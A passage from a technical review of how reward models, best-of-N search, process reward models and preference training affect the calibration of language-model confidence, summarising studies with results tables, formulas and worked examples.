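Here $\hat r$ is the score without the confidence line, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2 in the main experiments. If the average is 0.4, an answer that scores 1 receives 1.6 when its stated confidence is 1 and 0.4 when its stated confidence is 0.

The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The model answered without writing out its reasoning.

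| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO with confidence requests, original reward model | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

In the third row, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, and the original reward model had access to that score. Accuracy and ECE add up to 0.997 and AUROC is close to chance, as if the language model stated a confidence of 10 out of 10 for almost every answer. On grade-school maths, the same language model's accuracy and ECE add up to 1.000 and its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

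When the Llama model answered directly, PPO-M and PPO-C produced lower ECE than ordinary PPO on all six question sets, and accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. However, neither improved AUROC on CommonsenseQA over the model before PPO. ECE was lower there because the confidence scores were less inflated overall, not because they separated right and wrong answers better.

These corrected rewards could still push a search toward extreme confidence. PPO-C's adjustment is linear in $s$, so any answer with an above-average score gets the highest reward by stating 100% confidence, even if it is only 60% likely to be right. The loss for PPO-M compares high numbers with low ones but never 7 with 10, so it does not directly favour a moderately confident statement over a fully confident one. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier penalty that Damani and colleagues used, avoids this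 problem.

### Early tests with hedged and emphatic wording

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave an older open reward model questions about capital cities, paired with common ways to begin an answer. The model scored plain openings highest, at 4.03 on average, followed by emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" (0.82) and hedged ones such as "I think it's" (−1.86). Readers may still take a plain statement as confident, since participants in a separate experiment relied on plain and emphatic openings at about the same rate, nearly 90%.

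Zhou and colleagues traced the penalty to the human ratings used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. These comparisons did not hold content fixed, so some hedged responses may also have been worse in other ways.

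Language models that act as judges can take the place of a reward model, and *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five of them with a benchmark called EMBER. Its authors added hedges or emphatic phrases to answers without changing their substance. In one task, the judge saw a right and a wrong response to an instruction and had to choose the right one. Its accuracy depended on which response contained a hedge:

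| Judge | No hedges | Hedge in the right response | Hedge in the wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% |

The stronger judges were less affected, but their robustness depended on the task. When GPT-4o judged single answers against a reference, it accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were stated plainly but only 73.7% when they were hedged. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of them when they were hedged (88.5%) than when they were stated plainly (86.5%).

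Hedging barely affected human judges in the same study, whose accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Zhou and colleagues' result, because the EMBER participants judged correctness with a reference answer, whereas the raters in the preference data chose the response they liked better.

The penalty for hedging can also outweigh a difference in quality between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, responses from a stronger GPT model beat those from a weaker one 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's responses, it won only 22.8% of the time.

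### Current reward models

The bias persists in recent reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the leader on RewardBench 2, in *One Bias After Another*. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four multiple-choice question sets. They argue that a good reward model should prefer plain wording for a right answer and hedged wording for a wrong one, and should rank both versions of the right answer above both versions of the wrong one.

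The models usually scored unhedged wording higher, even for wrong answers. The RewardBench 2 leader, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 0.7% to 10% of the time, depending on the question set. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time.

Hedging a right answer also made it more likely to score below an unhedged wrong one. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across the question sets, before and after a correction that Fein and colleagues propose. A negative value means that the hedge raised accuracy.

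| Reward model | Fall in accuracy, in points | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The four newer reward models all have a larger penalty than DeBERTa, the model that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2024. Part of the difference may arise because DeBERTa was less accurate to begin with, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

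The preference for plain wording depended little on whether the reward model ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of the right answer in 99.7% of the questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it ranked wrongly. After the correction, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%, so the preference became a partial indicator of whether the model had ranked a question correctly.

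The correction works on the reward model's internal activations. Fein and colleagues average the activations for hedged answers and for plain ones, and take the difference as a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length 1. For each new response with activation $\mathbf{h}$, they subtract the part that lies along this direction:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

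With $\alpha = 1$, the whole component disappears. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

They also repeated a version of Leng and colleagues' test, adding a statement of "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the right answer. For each reward model, they measured the correlation between the confidence level it scored highest on a question and whether it ranked that question correctly. The correlation ranged from about 0 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, so some current models do, to some extent, favour higher confidence on questions they rank correctly, as they should. Applying the correction at full strength raised the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered it for Skywork-Llama-8B from 0.35 to 0.13, so developers would need to tune $\alpha$ for each model.

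Evidence on recent judges covers more biases but is less specific to confidence. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found that strong ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still highly susceptible to several. Preferences can also favour hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained an image-description model on a language-model judge's preferences, and the trained model used "appears to" and similar phrases about twice as often on three hallucination tests. Developers therefore have to check the direction of the bias for each scorer and task.

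### The effect on best-of-N

Suppose a base model writes eight responses that all give the same answer. Each states a confidence drawn at random from 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 1.0, and the reward differs only through that number, with higher numbers scoring higher. Best-of-8 then returns the response with the highest number. The chance that all eight numbers fall within the lowest $k$ of the six values is $(k/6)^8$, so the average stated confidence of the winner is

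$$1 - 0.1\sum_{k=1}^{5}\left(\frac{k}{6}\right)^8 \approx 0.97$$

The stated confidence of a single response averages 0.75, and choosing between just two candidates raises the average to 0.85. Selection doesn't change accuracy because every candidate gives the same answer. If such answers are correct 75% of the time regardless of stated confidence, selection raises the gap between mean confidence and accuracy from 0 to +0.22, and ECE from 0.15 to 0.22.

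This is an inference from the experiments on reward models, and no published study appears to have tested it by tracking stated confidence as N grows. Fein and colleagues ran best-of-64, but to test their correction for length bias. The closest evidence comes from Leng and colleagues, who ran PPO with the original reward model and prompts that asked the model to state its confidence. However, training can teach a model to state 10 out of 10 for every answer, whereas best-of-N can only choose among the confidence scores that the base model already produces.

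In practice, the score also depends on other features of the response. If scores are normally distributed and stated confidence rises linearly with them, selection raises average stated confidence by $\rho\, m_N\, \sigma_c$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and stated confidence, $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, and $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of stated confidence. With the example's $\sigma_c$ of 0.17 and a correlation of 0.3, best-of-8 would raise the average from 0.75 to about 0.82.

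Stated numbers also often vary less than in the example. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), their standard deviation across questions was 7.0 percentage points for Claude Fable 5 and 5.2 for DeepSeek V4. If answers to a single question varied as much, best-of-8 could add at most about 10 and 7 points, respectively, under the same formula. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that models gave high numbers to right and wrong answers alike, which leaves little room for selection to raise them.

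Selection may have a larger effect on confidence expressed in words. In situations that called for uncertainty, the model in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) wrongly expressed certainty 80% of the time when it gave a number but 14% of the time when it used words. A reward model that always preferred certainty and chose from eight independent responses would raise that 14% to 70%, the chance that at least one of the eight sounds certain.

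The bias can also affect accuracy when the candidates give different answers. Zhou and colleagues found that 53% of emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of hedged ones, so favouring confident wording could sometimes help select the right answer. But it does harm when the right answer is hedged. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one only 46.3% of the time.

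Removing the confidence statement before scoring, as PPO-C does, would prevent the effect in the eight-candidate example. The remaining texts would be identical, so their scores would tie. If the system then chose one at random and restored its original confidence statement, average stated confidence would stay at 0.75.

With real responses, stated confidence might still rise if the reasoning in high-confidence answers also sounded more certain. Hedges inside sentences are harder to remove than a separate line, so dealing with them would mean rewriting the response or correcting the reward model itself. Asking for confidence only after an answer is selected would also keep the stated number from influencing the selection.

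## Experiments on reward scores and accuracy as search grows

A search can raise a reward score by finding better answers or by finding answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers can tell the two apart by recording both the score and the accuracy of the search's output on questions with known answers.

### Process reward models read as probabilities

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a process reward model's score for a partial solution matches the chance of reaching the right answer, so that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance. Six base models each wrote eight solutions per question. The researchers cut off every solution after each step and had the same model complete it eight more times from there. They used the share of completions that reached the right answer to estimate the true chance of success, then compared this estimate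 with the reward model's score.

Their main reward model was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best small open model on a benchmark for process reward models. The questions came from MATH-500 and from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder set of 60 problems. The table gives ECE before and after Park and colleagues' proposed correction. The two "R1" models learned to reason from the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

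| Base model | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Scores that were too high accounted for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH-500 and at least 97% on AIME. Part of the cause is that a process reward model scores the text without information about which model will continue it. A weak model and a strong one could write the same first step and receive the same score, although their chances of finishing correctly differ.

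The correction fine-tunes the reward model to predict three quantiles of the success rate (10%, 50% and 90%) instead of a single score. For a predicted quantile $\hat r$ at level $q$ and an observed success rate $\tilde p$, the loss is

$$q\,\max(0,\ \tilde p - \hat r) + (1-q)\,\max(0,\ \hat r - \tilde p)$$

At the 10% level, the training loss penalises an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, so training lowers that output until the true success rate exceeds it about 90% of the time. The "after" columns use the 50% output.

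Park and colleagues also tried standard corrections such as temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which apply one curve to every score. These helped when a reward model overestimated everything by a similar amount, but they usually failed on AIME when fitted to easier problems. The fine-tuned model can use the question and the step's position, so it can correct the same raw score by different amounts.

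The very low errors on AIME are partly due to the difficulty of the problems. Llama-3.2-1B solved 0.4% of them in a single attempt, so always predicting zero would have given an ECE close to zero. Park and colleagues also report a version of ECE that weights every bin equally, however few solutions it contains. For Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, this fell only from 0.46 to 0.40. The remaining error must be in bins with few solutions. On such hard problems, these are probably the high-scoring bins, from which a search would select.

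The errors in the table are also for ordinary partial solutions, not for solutions selected by a search. Selection changes both accuracy and scores. Choosing the best of 64 solutions raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 22.6% to 47.6%, which would narrow the gap between score and accuracy if the scores stayed the same. But the selected solution has the highest score of the 64, so the gap could just as well have widened.

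### The cost of overestimated success

Overestimation matters even before selection if a system uses the score to decide how many answers to generate. For a chance of success $p$ per attempt, the number of attempts needed to get at least one right answer with probability $C$ is

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)} \right\rceil$$

With $C = 0.99$, this is 44 attempts when $p = 0.1$ and 7 when $p = 0.5$. One attempt is enough only when $p$ is at least 0.99.

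Park and colleagues applied this rule to the reward model's score for each question before the base model had written anything, with a maximum of 64 attempts. With uncorrected scores, the rule allowed an average of 1.04 attempts per question on MATH-500 and 1.25 on AIME, where the base models solved between 0.4% and 14% of problems in one attempt. Accuracy stayed about the same as with a single attempt. With the corrected 10% quantile, R1-Qwen-7B reached 85.7% on MATH-500 using 31% of the maximum number of attempts, compared with 86.4% using all 64.

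A reward model can be well calibrated and still be bad at choosing answers. Park and colleagues describe another process reward model, ReasonEval, as already fairly well calibrated. Yet using it to choose among 64 solutions from R1-Llama-8B lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 67.3% for a single sample to 53.0%. Using the Qwen reward model, which was worse calibrated, raised accuracy from the same 67.3% to 82.4%.

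### Predicting a whole distribution

Quantile regression requires developers to fix the quantile levels before training, and its predicted quantiles can cross, for example when the 50% quantile falls below the 40% one. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with conditional optimal transport. The method learns a map from the distribution of raw scores to the distribution of observed success rates, and the map depends on the reward model's internal activations. For single numbers, the optimal map always preserves order, so the quantiles cannot cross and a developer can request any level.

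Using the full distribution of $p$ also changes the number of attempts. Suppose $p$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The formula gives 7 attempts for the average of 0.5, but the chance of at least one success in 7 attempts is only 76%, because they succeed only about half the time when $p$ is 0.1. Ma and colleagues therefore average the chance of success over the whole distribution before choosing N.

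With the Qwen reward model, the new method reduced ECE by an average of 70% on MATH-500 and 52% on AIME, compared with 47% and 25% for quantile regression. The comparison favours the new method in some respects. For quantile regression, Ma and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of the reward model, whereas Park and colleagues had also adjusted some of its internal weights. The MATH-500 figures also include questions used for training. After correction, ECE on AIME was still between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six base models. These values cannot be compared directly with Park and colleagues' results, because the errors before correction also differed.

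The method also depends on how well the reward model ranks solutions. When ReasonEval scored Qwen2.5-7B's solutions on MATH-500, the method worsened the Brier score from 0.143 to 0.216.

### Accuracy with thousands of candidates

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measured how reward and accuracy changed as the number of candidates grew to 8,192. They generated about 20,000 responses per question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), MATH, and the college maths and chemistry parts of MMLU. Four reward models, with between 1.4 billion and about 8 billion parameters, scored the responses.

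On GSM8K with the smallest reward model, OASST, accuracy rose at first and then fell as N grew, while the winning score kept rising. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy with 8,192 candidates, as a percentage of the base model's accuracy, so a value of 10 would mean a rise from 50% to 55%. The "cautious" rows are for InferenceTimePessimism, the algorithm Huang and colleagues propose.

| Base model | Method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
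|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini | Cautious | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | Best-of-N | −3.1 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Phi-3-Small | Cautious | 0.3 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Best-of-N | −12.1 | 22.5 | 58.3 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Cautious | 4.2 | 25.4 | 57.3 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | Best-of-N | −4.4 | 11.5 | 27.4 | 30.5 |
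| Llama-3-3B | Cautious | 5.2 | 14.4 | 27.5 | 29.7 |

Best-of-N did worse than a single response only when OASST was the reward model. With ArmoRM it produced large gains even at 8,192 candidates, although Leng and colleagues had found that ArmoRM gives higher scores to responses that state high confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. A biased reward model therefore doesn't always make selection harmful overall.

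The results on the other question sets are less certain. Standard errors are about 1 to 2 points on GSM8K but 5 to 10 on MMLU, where most differences between the two methods are too small to interpret. On MATH, the clearest decline was for Mistral-7B with OASST, where accuracy fell by 20% under best-of-N but rose by 10% under the cautious method.

### What a rising score means for confidence

Suppose a system converts the winning score into a probability with a fixed curve that rises with the score. Adding candidates never lowers the highest score, so average score confidence stays the same or rises with N. If it rises while accuracy stays flat or falls, confidence minus accuracy increases. A system that was calibrated or overconfident for single samples therefore becomes more overconfident, while an underconfident one would first move closer to calibration. Because of the optimiser's curse,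 overconfidence can also grow while accuracy improves, if confidence rises faster.

This conclusion does not extend to stated or token-probability confidence. Neither is computed from the reward score, so curves of reward and accuracy don't show how either changes as search grows. If the wrong answers with overly high reward scores tend to have low token probabilities, token-probability confidence could fall along with accuracy and stay calibrated. If those answers tend to be written in a confident style, stated confidence could rise as accuracy falls.

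### Limiting how far selection can go

Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a bound on regret, the expected quality lost relative to a better policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary responses, and let $R$ be the largest possible reward. Up to constant factors, and for large enough N, best-of-N's regret is at most

$$\frac{R\,K\ln(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

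The constant $K$ measures how rarely the base model produces the better policy's responses. For example, $K$ is 20 if the base model is right 5% of the time and the better policy gives only those right answers, in the same proportions. The left-hand term falls as $N$ grows, because a good response is more likely to appear among more candidates. The right-hand term doubles whenever $N$ quadruples, because a larger sample includes rarer responses, on which the reward model may be badly wrong even if its average error is small.

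Huang and colleagues designed InferenceTimePessimism to keep the benefit of more candidates without this growing risk:

1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find a threshold $\lambda$ for which the weights $w_i = \max\big(0,\ (r_i-\lambda)/\beta\big)$ average 1.
3. Draw responses one at a time and accept each with probability $w_i/M$, where $M = (R-\lambda)/\beta$. Return the first one accepted, or a final extra draw if N responses fail.

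The experiments used the same set of responses for steps 2 and 3. In the comparison across N, they returned the best-of-N answer when no response was accepted.

For the five invented DEEPSEEK scores of 0.60, 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10, with β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2375 and the weights are 3.625, 0.625, 0.625, 0.125 and 0. The top response has 73% of the total weight, compared with 88% under soft best-of-5 with the same β.

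InferenceTimePessimism can multiply a response's probability by at most about $M$, however many candidates it draws, whereas best-of-N can multiply it by up to N. In the experiments, InferenceTimePessimism's reward stopped rising beyond a certain number of candidates, and its accuracy rose almost steadily. Score confidence would also stop rising at that point, although it could already be too high.

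The table probably overstates the algorithm's practical advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but fixed best-of-N at 8,192 candidates. They found that the two methods performed similarly when they also tuned N.

### Whether best-of-N needs replacing

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the earlier analysis, which Block co-wrote, measured the wrong quantities. Doubling every reward score leaves best-of-N's choices unchanged but can greatly increase the squared error in the bound. Annotators also usually compare open-ended responses rather than grade them numerically, so the expected "true reward" may have no clear meaning.

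They measure a reward model's error by how often it ranks two ordinary responses contrary to the true preference, and success by win rate, the chance that the selected response beats an ordinary one, with ties counting half. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no other method that only samples and scores responses can guarantee much better results. They also construct cases in which InferenceTimePessimism does far worse than a simpler alternative.

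The disagreement mostly disappears when answers are simply right or wrong. If the base model is right with probability $p$ and the selected answer with probability $a$, the win rate is

$$\frac12 + \frac{a-p}{2}$$

so the policy with the highest win rate is also the most accurate. Huang and colleagues had already shown that tuned best-of-N is close to optimal in this case, and they suggest it as the reason for the small differences in their own experiments. For graded responses, win rate measures preference, not correctness.

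According to both papers, best-of-N over-optimises when N is too large. Finding the right N requires some measure of true quality, which HedgeTune also needs, and the best value can differ between questions. Sriraman and Block instead draw N responses and return one at random from the $N/M$ highest-scoring. With $M = 16$ and 1,024 candidates, their method picks from the top 64. Drawing more candidates with M fixed gives a better estimate of the cutoff for the top sixteenth but does not make the selection stricter.

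This rule would also simplify calibration. Once N is much larger than $M$, the distribution of selected scores hardly changes as N grows, so a curve that maps scores to probabilities, fitted to selected answers at one such N, should remain valid at larger ones. Best-of-N, by contrast, may need a new curve for each N.

### Easy questions and many samples

An average over a question set can hide questions on which the reward model does harm. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) report three weaknesses of reward models in reasoning tasks. Using a reward model can lower accuracy on simple questions, the model gets worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones as the number of samples grows, and it performs worse when the search produces very diverse answers. They add in their conference slides that best-of-N with a reward model sometimes does worse than a plain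 majority vote.

A simple example shows how these effects can arise together. Suppose a base model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time. Another 1% of its responses are wrong but score above every correct one, and the remaining 9% are wrong and score below every correct one. Best-of-N is right 97% of the time with two candidates, 92% with eight and only 53% with 64, because the chance of drawing at least one high-scoring wrong response has risen to 47%. A majority vote over 64 samples would almost never be wrong. On a hard question that the base model usually gets wrong, the vote fails and the reward model can help much more.

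Their remedy, CRISP, combines scores by final answer before choosing. The algorithm in *Fixing the Broken Compass* works as follows:

1. Generate a batch of responses and group them by final answer. If they all agree, return one immediately.
2. Add up the reward scores in each group and keep the groups with the highest totals.
3. Take the highest-scoring response from each of these groups and keep only its opening steps.
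4. Generate more responses that continue from these openings, then group and score everything again.
5. Repeat, keeping one more step of the openings each time, and finally return the best response from the top group.

Because scores are added within each group, one overrated response counts for little against many correct ones. The early exit removes the reward model's influence when the base model's responses all agree, which protects easy questions but also accepts mistakes that the base model always repeats. Li, Cao and colleagues report accuracy up to 5% higher than that of other methods that use a reward model at inference.

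CRISP makes agreement confidence, the share of responses that give the same answer, harder to interpret. Later responses continue from openings that the reward model helped select, so an answer's share can grow because the search steered responses toward it. Developers who want a share that reflects the base model's own probabilities can take it from the first batch.

### QAlign compared with selection and voting

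QAlign uses the reward model differently, to tilt the distribution it samples from, with β fixed, and then votes among the samples. Faria and Smith first tested it with a Llama 8-billion-parameter model and a reward model they had trained for maths, generating 4,096 solutions per problem. As computation grew on GSM8K, best-of-N was ahead of QAlign for a time, but its error rate eventually rose while QAlign's kept falling. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems and adds irrelevant clauses, best-of-N and weighted voting lost more accuracy than plain voting, probably because the reward model had learned patterns specific to GSM8K. With enough computation, QAlign matched plain voting on GSM-Symbolic.

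Their second experiment used Tülu 3, an open family of models, and a general-purpose reward model. It included TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, MMLU-Redux, a corrected part of MMLU, and IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions. Every method had 1,024 samples per question:

| Question set | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | Preference-trained model, majority vote |
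|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

Best-of-N scored 18 points lower than plain voting on MATH-500, and it began to decline at a smaller computing budget than with the specialised reward model. It was still better than no search. QAlign's average was 57% higher than that of a single response, so a single response averaged about 43%. Weighted voting has a low average mainly because of IFEval. That set has no final answers to vote on, so each method instead returned the response whose wording overlapped most with the others. Weighted voting beat plain voting on three of the four sets with definite answers.

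The last column gives results for the same base model after fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With equal computation at inference, the DPO model scored slightly higher than QAlign on GSM8K, MMLU-Redux and IFEval. QAlign's higher average comes mostly from a 6-point lead on TruthfulQA. The comparison excludes the computation needed to train on 271,000 preference pairs, which is done only once, whereas QAlign needs its 1,024 samples for every question.

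## Comparison with training toward a reward

Developers can also raise reward by training the language model, and several studies measure calibration before and after such training. Their results are indirect evidence about test-time search, because both make high-reward responses more likely. But training changes the model's weights, so some of its effects on confidence don't occur when the weights are frozen.

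### Why training results are evidence

Reinforcement learning usually maximises expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the original model. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the standard form, in which the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the original model. The tilted distribution maximises this objective, so it is the best possible result of training. DPO has the same target. With the same reward and β, a perfectly trained model and a very long QAlign chain would give the same answers with the same probabilities.

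Real training departs from this ideal. A trained model has to generalise from its training questions, whereas a search scores responses to the question it is answering. Training can also change the confidence a model states when asked, and the probability of text that no reward model scored. Some training runs, including those of Damani and colleagues, have no penalty. They therefore have no fixed target, and further training keeps moving probability toward the responses with the highest rewards, much as a larger N does in best-of-N.

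### Preference training

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters after preference training. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Confidence was the chosen letter's share of the total probability of all four letters. ECE ranged from 0.142 to 0.201.

Xiao and colleagues blame "preference collapse". If 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, a model that matched them would give the preferred response 70% of the pair's total probability. Preference-trained models typically give it more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.85. If the two responses start out equally likely, a tilt with β = 1 gives the preferred one exactly 70%, but a tilt with β = 0.1 gives it 99.98%. According to Xiao and colleagues,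 the collapse spreads to multiple-choice questions, where a model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is right.

These four models are probably worse calibrated than average, because Xiao and colleagues chose them partly for their poor calibration. The team passed over the official Llama-3.1-8B partly because it was fairly well calibrated in their tests.

Much of the error was general overconfidence, so dividing the logits by a single fitted temperature removed 42% to 60% of the ECE. Fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled questions lowered ECE further, to between 0.024 and 0.065, and raised accuracy by up to 4 points.

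*CATTO* (Parikh, Sai and colleagues, 2026) gives a before-and-after comparison for one model, Qwen3-4B. They first fine-tuned it on correct answers, then applied DPO, with or without an extra calibration loss called CATTO. The table shows ECE on five sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. In the last three columns, the model was trained on a different set, MMLU.

| Question set | Fine-tuned | DPO | DPO + CATTO | Fine-tuned on MMLU | DPO on MMLU | DPO + CATTO on MMLU |
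|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.217 | 0.194 | 0.151 | 0.398 | 0.406 | 0.302 |
| SNLI | 0.252 | 0.267 | 0.191 | 0.185 | 0.177 | 0.162 |
| ANLI | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.225 | 0.174 | 0.233 | 0.160 |
| TLDR | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.260 | 0.335 | 0.351 | 0.312 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.258 | 0.259 | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.231 | 0.176 |

DPO made calibration worse on four of the five sets in each setting. When the model was trained and tested on the same set, three of the four increases in miscalibration were below 0.005. The increases were larger on unfamiliar questions, up to 0.059. Most of the miscalibration existed before preference training.

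The CATTO loss lowered ECE in every column, although it isn't a proper scoring rule. It approximates the average absolute difference between confidence and correctness. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, that difference averages 0.42 at 70% confidence and 0.30 at 100% confidence, so minimising the loss pushes confidence towards an extreme instead of the calibrated value. This may be one reason ECE stayed at 0.15 or more on every set.

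### Falling entropy

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) tracked the entropy of the first token in a response while training a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The training used ArmoRM as the reward model and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Entropy fell steadily throughout training. In a separate test, average entropy was 1.516 after one pass through high-reward data and 2.439 after one pass through low-reward data.

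Tomihari's explanation depends on how weight updates spread between prompts. A training step raises the probability of the tokens in a rewarded response. The model's internal representations of different inputs point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61, so the same step also raises those tokens' probability for other inputs. The rewarded responses are the model's own samples and contain mostly tokens that were already likely, so training makes those tokens even more likely.

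Lower entropy does not by itself mean worse calibration, because accuracy may rise as well. Tomihari used open-ended prompts and did not measure accuracy. The study also compared training with search by applying best-of-N to both the original and the trained model, and the gap between their rewards narrowed as N grew. Training therefore helped partly by making the model more likely to give good responses it was already capable of.

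### Rewarding correctness and calibration

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions were hard to answer with certainty. One version of the model received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another used their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which also asks for a stated confidence $q$ and subtracts a Brier penalty:

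$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is the correctness reward. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This grows with $p$, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. The table shows results for stated confidence on HotpotQA and averaged over six other question sets. In the third row, the answers come from the correctness-trained model, and the confidence comes from a second model trained to predict whether those answers are right.

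| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

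Correctness training lowered ECE on HotpotQA and raised it on the other datasets, but stated confidence probably rose in both cases. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, and this sum rose from 0.93 to 1.00 on HotpotQA and on the other datasets. The model apparently came to state about 100% confidence in every answer, which fits its AUROC of 0.50. ECE fell on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose by 23 points.

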